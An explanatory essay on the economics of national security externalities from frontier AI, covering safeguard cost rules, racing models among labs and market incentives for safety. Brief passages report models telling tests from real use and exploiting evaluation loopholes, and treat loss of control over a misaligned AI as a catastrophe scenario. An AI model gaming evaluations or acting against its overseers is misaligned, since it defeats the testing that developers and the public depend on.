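# National security externalities of frontier AI: costs that developers do not bear, and proposals to make them count

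## What a national security externality is

A national security externality is a side effect that changes a country's exposure to attack, coercion by other states or loss of strategic position, and that falls on people who had no say in the activity that caused it. The term applies the economic concept of an externality to national security, which people usually leave to governments. Writers on technology policy now use it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those not yet released.

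The private companies that train these models (developers) decide what to build, how much to test it, who may use it and when. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of zero-day exploits, which are ways into software through flaws that its makers do not yet know about. Anthropic withheld the model from public release. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the episode and notes that the safeguards developers build into their models are discretionary. Had Anthropic released Mythos anyway, most of the damage from any resulting attacks would have fallen on the organisations running the flawed software, many of which had never bought anything from Anthropic.

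### Private cost and social cost

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision and does not show up in what the decision-maker pays or earns. The private cost of an activity is what the person or firm doing it pays, and the social cost also includes the costs to everyone else. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the common example of pollution. A factory owner pays for fuel and labour, but the smoke leaves the neighbours with medical bills, a worse life at home and lost tourism. Since the owner weighs only the private cost, the factory produces more than it would if the owner bore the full social cost. To internalise a cost is to bear it, by choice or under compulsion, so that it enters one's decisions.

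Economists have two classic remedies for externalities. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might settle the matter themselves. For example, a landlord can pay a polluter to cut the smoke, and both gain if the payment is more than the polluter's lost profit but less than the rise in rents. Helbling explains that this works only if property rights are well defined, transaction costs are low, and neither side knows much more than the other.

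Frontier AI fails on all three counts. A water company cannot tell whether an attacker will use a model against it next year, or which one. Thousands of other possible victims would have to join the same negotiation. The developer knows far more about its model than any of them do, and no law gives the water company a clear right, which it could enforce or sell, to be free of model-assisted attacks. There is also a free-rider problem. Security is largely a public good, because nobody can easily exclude others from it and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. A water company that paid a developer to add a safeguard would also protect every other water company for free, so each has reason to wait for another to pay.

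Some harms fall outside the definition. If a bank buys access to a model and loses money through the model's errors, at least part of that loss is not an externality, because the bank, as a customer, could have negotiated the contract, tested the product or gone elsewhere. A harm also stops being an externality if the developer compensates the victim in full.

### What makes it a matter of national security

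Most externalities of AI have little to do with national security. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list harms ranging from carbon emissions and lost privacy to discrimination in hiring, few of which leave a state more open to attack or coercion. Cybersecurity is an exception. They write that recent frontier models have reduced the effort, cost and skill needed for offensive hacking, and that victims and institutions bear most of the resulting costs. These are direct losses from attacks, legal burdens, and spending on insurance and on hardening systems against future attacks. A hospital that spends more on defence because capable models exist has borne a cost even if nobody ever attacks it.

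A few terms recur in this debate. A technology is dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. A model that finds software flaws is a clear example, because people can use its findings to repair the flaws or to exploit them. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, health care, finance and communications. Economic security is a state's protection against losing supplies, technology or markets in ways that others could exploit.

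Harm can come from misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, or from misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In cases of misuse, only the uplift should be attributed to the developer, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with what other available means would have allowed. If an attacker could have done the same damage with a search engine and a week of work, the model provided little uplift. The stakes of a release decision are higher for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a skilled user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

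The phrase "security externality" comes from the study of international trade, where Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield based an argument on it in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). Trade makes both partners richer, and a richer country can put more resources into its armed forces. Merchants consider only their own profits, so they ignore the harm to their fellow citizens when they sell to an adversary and the benefit when they sell to an ally. Governments do care about military power, so they have a reason to treat the two kinds of trade differently. Gowa and Mansfield predicted that trade would be freer within alliances than across them, and tested the prediction on eighty years of data beginning in 1905. They found that alliances had a large effect on trade between pairs of countries, and that the effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when several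 did.

Gowa and Mansfield's argument also applies to AI, with one change. In their account, power grows indirectly, through income. A frontier model may itself be a source of power, so selling one may affect security more directly. In both cases, the effect can occur without anyone intending harm, and whether it helps or harms security depends on who ends up with the goods.

Security externalities can also be positive. If a developer's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the software's maker repairs it, everyone who runs that software is safer, though most of them pay the developer nothing. Economic theory predicts too little of this activity, as it does of basic research, because the private return is smaller than the social return. The current size of the benefit is uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, says frontier AI may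 become an important input to defending critical infrastructure. It calls other countries' resulting dependence on foreign models a prospective exposure, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The same model can protect some people, endanger others and make still others dependent on a foreign supplier. A policy that counted only the dangers would also discourage the protection.

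### Real effects and price effects

The AI boom also affects outsiders by changing prices, and economists distinguish these effects from direct harms, such as smoke damaging people's lungs. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) explain the distinction in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. A technological externality directly changes someone's well-being or profit. A pecuniary externality works only through prices and by itself causes no inefficiency.

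A price rise moves money from buyers to sellers, whereas nobody receives the health that neighbours lose to smoke. For example, data centres are buying so many memory chips that phones are getting more expensive. The market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 16.5 percent more in 2027, at $682, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. This resembles an externality because the phone's buyer was no party to any data-centre contract, but somebody receives the extra money. If a chip's price rises by $5 and buyers still take a million of them, buyers are $5 million worse off and sellers $5 million better off. The people who stop buying lose very little if the rise is small, because the chip was worth only about its old price to them. The higher price also usefully steers scarce capacity to the customers willing to pay most for it,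 a mechanism that Fortune (2026) described in an article on Apple's price increases.

That result depends on conditions that the chip market may not fully meet. Buyers' losses and sellers' gains cancel only if the sellers' profits go to people within the economy in question. The United States relies on three memory makers, two of them Korean, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, so much of what American buyers lose goes abroad. With so few sellers, competition may also be weak. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that price changes have real welfare consequences where there is monopoly, imperfect information or a missing market, which they say describes practically every economy. The distinction is therefore a starting point, and a price effect can still matter.

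Faivre and Cen go further and count higher water and electricity bills near data centres as an externality. Their case is stronger here than it would be for phones. If a utility builds capacity for data centres that then use less than expected, it may, if the regulator agrees, recover the cost from other customers, including households whose consumption never changed. This is closer to making those customers pay someone else's costs than to an ordinary rise in a market price.

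A rise in phone prices becomes a security problem only when it changes what an adversary could do, for instance by leaving a country short of a component that another state controls.

### When a safeguard is worth buying

A developer may be taking enough care even if other people bear a cost. Showing that it takes too little requires comparing the care it takes with the care it should take, and a simple rule makes this comparison possible.

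Suppose a safeguard costs c. It might be a longer round of testing, a better filter or tighter security around the model. It lowers the probability of some loss L by an amount Δp. On average, then, the safeguard saves Δp × L, and society gains if

Δp × L > c.

The developer does the same sum with a smaller number in it. Call s its internalised share, the fraction of the expected social loss that the company itself expects to bear. It buys the safeguard only if

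s × Δp × L > c.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. This reduces society's expected loss by 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, for a net gain of $300 million after paying for the safeguard. But a company that expects to bear a tenth of the loss would gain only $50 million from the safeguard, so the company wouldn't buy it. It would buy the safeguard only if it expected to bear more than 40 percent of the loss.

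In the same example, the externality does harm only if the safeguard costs between $50 million and $500 million. In that range, the safeguard is worth having for society, but the company has no reason to pay for it. At $30 million, the company would buy it unprompted, even with its 10 percent share, and at $600 million, society would not want it either. Raising s narrows the range by raising its lower end.

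A company's share of the loss covers everything it expects to lose itself, including court damages, fines, customers who leave, a lower stock price, and harm to its own systems. The share tends to shrink as the loss grows, because no company can pay out more than it has. But it can also exceed one. A company could lose more business over a minor incident than the incident cost the public, and would then be too careful.

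*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a close parallel in an economic model of competing AI companies, where a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out what all of them have at stake. When deciding how fast to go, each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, which is one third if there are three companies. In the example above, a one-third share would be worth about $167 million, still less than the price. One third also overstates how much of the total harm a company counts, because it is a fraction of the companies' combined loss and leaves out what the rest of society would lose.

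Most of the real disagreement is about what the rule leaves out. It assumes that Δp is known. A developer that believed its safeguard cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points would put the benefit at $100 million and decline to adopt it, even if the developer bore the entire loss. That would be a factual mistake or a difference of opinion, and better incentives would correct it only by giving the company a reason to find out how much the safeguard reduces the risk. The rule also values a small chance of a huge loss at its average, while a country might reasonably pay more than that to avoid a disaster it could not recover from.

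Δp also depends on competitors. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model without the safeguard, one company's restraint does little to lower the overall probability, and Δp may be close to zero. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once, can make the same safeguard far more valuable. Finally, the company may not bear all of c. When the safeguard is a delay, customers wait, and so do defenders who could have used the model to repair their systems. Society's sum should include those costs too.

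### Three channels and three disputes

Frontier AI can harm national security in three main ways. An attacker helped by a model, or a model acting on its own, can disrupt critical infrastructure, leaving its operators and the public to bear the losses. Relations between states can suffer when a developer's model does damage abroad and the developer's home government has to answer for it. A country's economic security can weaken when developers' choices leave it dependent on supplies, technology or markets that others could use against it.

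People who accept the definitions so far still disagree about whether developers are careful enough, and their disagreements correspond fairly well to the terms of the rule.

Many think s is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, points out that many potential harms of AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to reduce them. It adds that firms that spend heavily on reducing these harms may lose ground to faster rivals.

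Others reply that s is higher than it looks, because buyers care about safety and can buy elsewhere. CNAS finds this more plausible for governments and large firms, which tend to be cautious customers, than for consumers, who often cannot judge what they are buying. A company that uses its most powerful models internally has no outside buyer to satisfy.

A third group focuses on c. If caution slows American developers while Chinese ones carry on, the cost of a safeguard includes some of the country's lead, and losing that lead would itself make the country less secure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes this reasoning and traces it through the companies' own submissions to the US government and the claim by Anthropic's leadership that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. It argues that the framing encourages acceleration over regulation. CNAS warns that pausing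 until every risk is resolved could lose the United States its position, but that racing to keep it could make misuse and misalignment lower priorities.

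## The case that companies take more risk than society would choose

A well-run company could weigh its own costs and benefits correctly and still take less care than society would choose, so the case does not depend on developers being reckless. Several mechanisms could produce this result, and someone who doubts one can still accept the others.

### Losses that fall on strangers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect many harms from AI to fall on outsiders, just as a car's faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian. Some of the people harmed may not have been born yet, and they would have little ability to sue the company or switch to a competitor.

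A car maker may have to pay when its car injures a pedestrian, because investigators can usually work out which car did the damage and why. Tracing harm to an AI model is much harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A hospital that is hacked sees the intrusion but not which AI model the attacker used, if any. If the harm is spread thinly over many victims, each has too little at stake to go to court, and if it appears years later, the managers responsible may have left. Suppose the law made a developer pay in full for every loss traced to it, but victims could trace only one loss in five and recovered their money in only half of those cases. The developer would expect to pay for a tenth of the losses it caused.

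How much too little would such a company spend? Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 that economists still use for questions like this, and in 2015 they and two colleagues extended it to losses that fall on outsiders. A firm spends z on security, which lowers the probability of a breach to S(z), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm minimises

S(z) × L + z,

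where L is its own loss from a breach. Society would add the outsiders' loss E and minimise S(z) × (L + E) + z.

Suppose that spending z million dollars on security cuts the chance of a breach from 10 percent to 10/(1 + z) percent. A firm that would lose $40 million in a breach does best by spending $1 million, which halves the chance to 5 percent. If outsiders would lose another $120 million, the best amount for society is $3 million, which lowers the chance to 2.5 percent. A developer guarding its model's trained parameters against theft faces this kind of choice. It would mainly lose a trade secret, but outsiders would bear the harm from whatever a criminal gang or a foreign army did with the stolen model.

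The model also limits how much extra spending outsiders' losses can justify. For the kinds of breach function that Gordon and Loeb studied, the limit is about 37 percent of the loss outsiders can expect. In the example, that expected loss is $12 million (10 percent of $120 million), so the limit is about $4.4 million.

### Security that depends on other companies

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm controls its own risk. In practice, a company's risk often depends partly on what other companies do, which can further reduce its reason to spend on security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with airlines, which can lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that another airline failed to check.

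Let p be the chance that an unprotected company suffers a disaster through its own weakness, and q the chance that an unprotected partner passes one on. The disaster costs L and can happen only once. Protection is worth p × L to the company if its partner is protected, but only p × (1 − q) × L if the partner is unprotected, because with probability q the disaster would have come through the partner anyway.

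With a loss of $100 million, p at 10 percent and q at 20 percent, protection is worth $10 million to a company if its partner is protected and $8 million if its partner is not. If protection costs $9 million, each company will buy it only if the other does, so it is stable for both to invest or for neither to. Kunreuther and Heal found this pattern across a wide range of costs and risks among identical companies. They also found cases in which the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected companies grows. In the example, ten unprotected partners would cut the value of protection to about $1.1 million.

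Something similar could happen among AI developers. Suppose three companies hold models of roughly equal power, and a theft from any one of them would bring the same public anger and emergency regulation on all three. Each company gains less from guarding its own model well if thieves can take a rival's instead.

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) identifies when such a group will tip, meaning that investment by a few companies makes investing worthwhile for the rest. A government might then need to get only those few to invest. But in this basic version, the companies count only losses to one another. They ignore harm to outsiders, such as a hospital attacked with the stolen model, even when every company protects itself.

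### Safety research that rivals can use

Some precautions protect only the company that takes them, but competitors can benefit from a discovery about how to make models safer by reading about it or hiring the people who made it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has two features that usually lead companies to do too little research: its benefits spill over to others, as economists consistently find with intangible assets such as algorithms, and its costs are fixed and come at the start. The paper concludes that such research is close to a public good.

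For example, a project that costs $30 million and is worth $15 million to each of three developers would be worth $45 million to them as a group, but none of them would fund it alone.

The argument that companies underinvest in safety research is stronger for work that customers would not notice, such as measuring how much a model would help a novice attacker. It is weaker for techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably, because these also improve the product, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for them.

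### The pressure to be first

The argument so far does not depend on speed. If there is also a prize for finishing first, safety has a further downside for a company, because it could lose the race by taking the time to be careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1 (this s is not the internalised share). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams may also care who wins. The model measures this as enmity, e, which is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

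When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. It becomes likelier to win, and it becomes likelier to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, the effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Set μ to 1. Two teams with maximum enmity choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams choose 1/5, and the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the danger disappears.

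These numbers come from a hypothetical contest, but they show that companies can take dangerous shortcuts even when they fully count their own losses from a disaster, if losing to a rival is bad enough. The result also depends on a real advantage to being first, without which much of the pressure to take shortcuts would disappear. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

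Drug companies also race one another, but they seldom race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* makes the same comparison and finds that AI lacks these stabilising mechanisms. It gives algorithmic trading as a closer parallel. Firms gained from trading faster, so they adopted the software widely before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to sudden market crashes.

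Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put volunteers in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round, and unsafe development one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

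The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. When the researchers reanalyzed the data from 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. Players were much more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included.

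The researchers had not planned these later analyses in advance, and volunteers playing for small sums are very different from a company with a board and a legal department. Nobody outside the game could get hurt, either, so it did not test externalities themselves. Still, a large increase in what players stood to lose from failure changed very little in this race. That null result casts some doubt on fixing the problem only by making companies lose more when they fail.

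### Gan's three labs

Gan tries to determine how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from the fact that others share the danger. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what fraction of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

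The catastrophe in the model is mainly loss of control over a misaligned AI. The danger rises with the AI's capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up over time. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

Gan reduces a lab's choice to how much another month of delay must cut the total hazard before the lab will accept the delay.

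1. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the only cost of a month is that the payoff comes later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent. The labs accept the delay if it cuts the hazard by at least that much.
2. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it needs a cut three times as large, or 0.75 percent.
3. A lab acting alone also improves its odds of winning the prize by arriving earlier. Gan's figures make this worth another 2.5 percent a month, for a total private gain from speed of 2.75 percent.
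4. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, it needs a cut of three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the common rule's figure.

The table shows what follows if racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Situation | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
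| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize remains, each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, each lab counts a third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. The common rule stretches it to 69.

Gan considers two forces that make racing more dangerous than the common rule, which are the contest itself and the labs' failure to count all the hazard they add. The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes the labs count all the hazard, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.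 The order matters because the two forces multiply. When labs count only a third of the hazard, every private gain, including the prize, weighs three times as much against it as it would if they counted all of it.

The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also runs the model with 25 percent. At 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if second, and 44 percent on average, so the hazard that labs impose on one another explains the larger share. Below about 12 percent, labs in the model do not choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates run from 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

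The 18 months is also an input. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then calculates how attractive the prize must be for that to make sense. The model attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the shared hazard can't explain. If labs race because they underestimate the danger, the model would still attribute their behavior to the prize. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. How the two forces combine is more informative because it doesn't depend on the 75 percent.

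One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to the common rule's level, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab. Requiring more safety work from every lab also helps, but the labs offset some of the gain by racing faster. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, to leave the race as fast as before.

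A common rule in this model is severe, because putting 0.06 percent of computing power into research is close to stopping. The labs can accept it so readily because the model leaves out their revenue from customers. When Gan caps the delay at 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and still carries a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow the labs to the common rule's pace, because each lab's work would advance all of them together and none could get ahead. This is a poor tradeoff for national security, since the findings would also reach attackers and foreign rivals. Gan acknowledges that foreign rivals would get them but leaves this out of the model.

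Even the common rule serves only the three labs' joint interest and leaves out what everyone else would lose. If outsiders stood to lose nine dollars for every dollar the labs had at risk, each lab would count only a thirtieth of the total harm, and the common rule would be too lax. The catastrophe Gan considers ruins the company that causes it, but an attack that shuts down a water system may leave every developer in business.

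### When everyone would lose

It seems natural to think that a big enough disaster would frighten everyone into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Tan first posted the model in December 2025 and wrote it with countries as well as companies in mind. Two players could each deploy a very powerful AI. Whoever goes first pays a cost I and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

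leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: −(1 − π) × D.

A player deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two lines. The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever π × V is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deploying a system costs $10 billion and has an even chance of producing either $60 billion in value for the player who deploys first or a catastrophe that costs each player $100 billion. The leader can expect to lose $30 billion, and the follower $50 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each would rather deploy than wait for the other to do it. If the catastrophe cost each player $1 trillion, leading would still be $20 billion better than following. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

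Waiting protects nobody in Tan's race, but in a nuclear standoff a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, because the other side fears retaliation. The damage from a war then counts only against attacking, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive an attack becomes.

A player who also believes itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives itself a 50 percent chance of success and its rival 40 percent, the advantage of leading in the $100 billion example rises from $20 billion to $30 billion. With a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the advantage rises to $120 billion, so the players who fear disaster most may race hardest.

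The conclusion depends on what happens when one player holds back. Tan assumes that the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily in the background. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan's. When the risk is low the firms race, when it is high they don't race forever, and in between either can happen. A firm can pause without falling behind if it can see its rival pausing and start again when the rival does.

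The two firms are jointly better off keeping to the pace of safety research than racing only if the hazard of racing is at least as large as the growth in profits they give up by slowing down. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In their model, teams choose once and can't react, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to take more risk. I think Fudenberg and Koh's setting is closer to how developers behave, because companies release models repeatedly and adjust to one another.

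Their conclusion gives little reason to expect restraint over harms to outsiders, though. The firms hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting social losses as well would make restraint easier. But a loss that falls only on outsiders doesn't enter either firm's payoff. The result is the same as in Tan's model, and it requires no assumption about what the rival will do. Companies have much weaker reasons to avoid a disaster that would cripple a hospital network but leave their own business intact than to avoid one that would destroy them.

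### Ignorance or indifference

A sceptic can accept these models and still think the main problem lies elsewhere. A catastrophe would harm developers and their families too. Perhaps developers take too much risk because nobody can foresee what a powerful model will do once millions of people are using it. A company that doesn't know the consequences of its actions needs different treatment from one that knows them but leaves others to bear the harm.

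Two hypothetical developers are each about to release a model with a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cost society $5 billion. A $20 million repair would remove the danger. The first developer knows the odds but expects to bear only 2 percent of the loss, so the repair is worth $10 million to it and it skips the repair. It would change its mind if its share rose above 4 percent. The second expects to bear the whole loss but believes the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, so it values the repair at only $5 million. Making it liable for twice the damage still wouldn't persuade it to make the repair, but a convincing test result would.

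Charging the mistaken developer more than four times the damage would work, but the same charge would make better-informed companies far too cautious. The government may also not know the right charge. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that overconfident companies may invest too little in reducing it. Remedies that produce knowledge, such as outside testing, incident reports and gradual release, are more promising where ignorance is the problem.

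The objection is largely right, but companies can often pay to learn more about the risks. Suppose the $20 million buys a test that would find the flaw, which then costs almost nothing to repair. Society would gain about $480 million after the cost of the test. A developer that bears 2 percent of the loss would save only $10 million, less than the test costs, so it would not buy the test, and the externality would be the reason it did not know about the flaw.

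Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. The cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, but the cost of checking the work depends on human time and attention. As the gap widens, companies can profit from deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, while the risk spreads to everyone else. Companies may be tempted to have AI do the checking, but the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

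Spending more on testing can't remove all of the uncertainty, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could test in good faith and still miss a dangerous capability. Better testing methods would help every developer, so no single company has enough reason to fund the research.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos fits the sceptic's view fairly well, because the company held back once it knew of the danger. But the decision only shows how a company acted after it had paid to look for danger. How many other companies would pay to look depends on how much of the loss they expect to bear.

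## The case that markets already make companies careful

A developer can lose a great deal from a security failure even if it never goes to court or compensates a victim. Customers can cancel their contracts, investors can sell, skilled staff can leave and governments can step in. These losses are part of the internalised share, so a company that expects them might take nearly as much care as society would want. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, summed up the argument at the White House in September 2026: "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026) calls this the day's credo in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

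The argument works only if the people who can punish a company notice its failures and care about them.

### What different customers will pay for

CNAS divides the demand for frontier AI into four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and the developers themselves, which can keep a model for their own use. Which market turns out to be most profitable matters for security, because developers build what their best customers want.

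Business customers look the most likely to push developers to be careful. An established company that lets a model act on its systems wants to know how the model will behave, has regulators to satisfy, and employs security staff who might notice if the model behaves oddly. An electricity company has more reason than most to be careful, because a model that disrupted the supply could bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation. CNAS reports that people in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue, and Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them. Developers might therefore compete to show that their models are reliable.

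But buyers can reward a developer for safety only if they can tell how safe its products are. Developers publish a model card with each new model, describing its abilities and test results, but the cards follow no common format and seem to be written mainly for other developers. Outside testers such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, write mostly for researchers. A business comparing two products can't easily use this information to judge the risk in its own setting, so it may buy something riskier than it wanted, or buy nothing. When CNAS published its paper in May 2026, only 18 percent of American businesses used AI for any business function, according to Census Bureau surveys cited in the paper.

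The safety a business wants also differs from the safety outsiders need. A bank cares a lot about whether a model leaks its customers' records or deletes a database, but it usually loses nothing if somebody else uses the same model to hack a hospital. The bank's business therefore gives the developer a reason to prevent failures inside the bank, but much less reason to prevent misuse by other customers, a few of whom would pay for weaker safeguards. CNAS expects some benefit to spill over to national security but calls the spillover imperfect. It is probably larger for misalignment than for misuse, because a model that follows its instructions at the bank is more likely to follow them elsewhere.

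Consumers put less pressure on companies to be careful. Someone who worries about hackers stealing their personal data may not care whether the app on their phone adds to everyone else's cyber risk. Consumer products earn money from advertising and small subscriptions, so their makers try to attract many users and keep them engaged. CNAS adds that, judging by earlier online services, people put little value on understanding how companies use their data or what the terms and conditions say.

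Governments are the most cautious buyers, especially for military uses, where an unpredictable system could get people killed. They are also the customers most likely to consider the harm a catastrophe would do, because they would have to deal with it. If a government sets strict safety requirements for the models it buys, private buyers may copy them. But a government can also ask a developer to remove safeguards that get in the way of military or police work. CNAS gives Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon as an example.

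Market pressure does not apply to a model that a developer keeps for itself, though fewer people can misuse such a model. The developer may spend less on safeguards because it assumes nobody else will ever use the model, but the model could still leak. CNAS imagines a biotech company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Leading developers already use their own models to write the code for the next ones, so a company can be using the newest capabilities before any customer can ask about them.

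### Competition and who pays for safety

A business that wants a safer model gives the developer a reason to build one only if some of the business's money reaches the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) calculates how much would. It analyzes a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers but the provider doesn't.

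The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains over fees with each agency separately. Each agency can pay for further training on its own data, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the agency adds. Even a perfectly trained model would leave a cost of a. The size of b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β how quickly more data prevents them. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data, because general training suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own records do.

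Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That is a gain for the agency, but the industry as a whole gains much less, because another agency has lost those customers. With m agencies whose products have a similarity of γ (near 0 if they barely compete, near 1 if they are almost interchangeable), each agency values a cut in its own costs

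(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as highly as the industry would. For five agencies with γ at 0.5, that is about 2.3 times. If β is 1, each agency ends up with a model trained on about 53 percent more safety data than the industry would choose.

More competition does not always mean more safety. Extra rivals also shrink each agency's profits, and in Tsoy's results each agency then aims for less safety. Industry profit is a low standard, too, because the same five agencies still choose a safety level slightly below the best one once consumers' gains are counted. They would exceed that best level only if competition were fiercer.

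The provider's safety work helps every agency at once, but the provider bargains with them only after it has spent the money, and it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose better training costs $70 million and saves ten agencies $10 million each. If the provider can recover only half of that $100 million in higher fees, it skips the training. The agencies would gladly fund the training together, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate separately. The shortfall can be large. If a provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that the industry would want from it, assuming the agencies would do some training of their own in either case.

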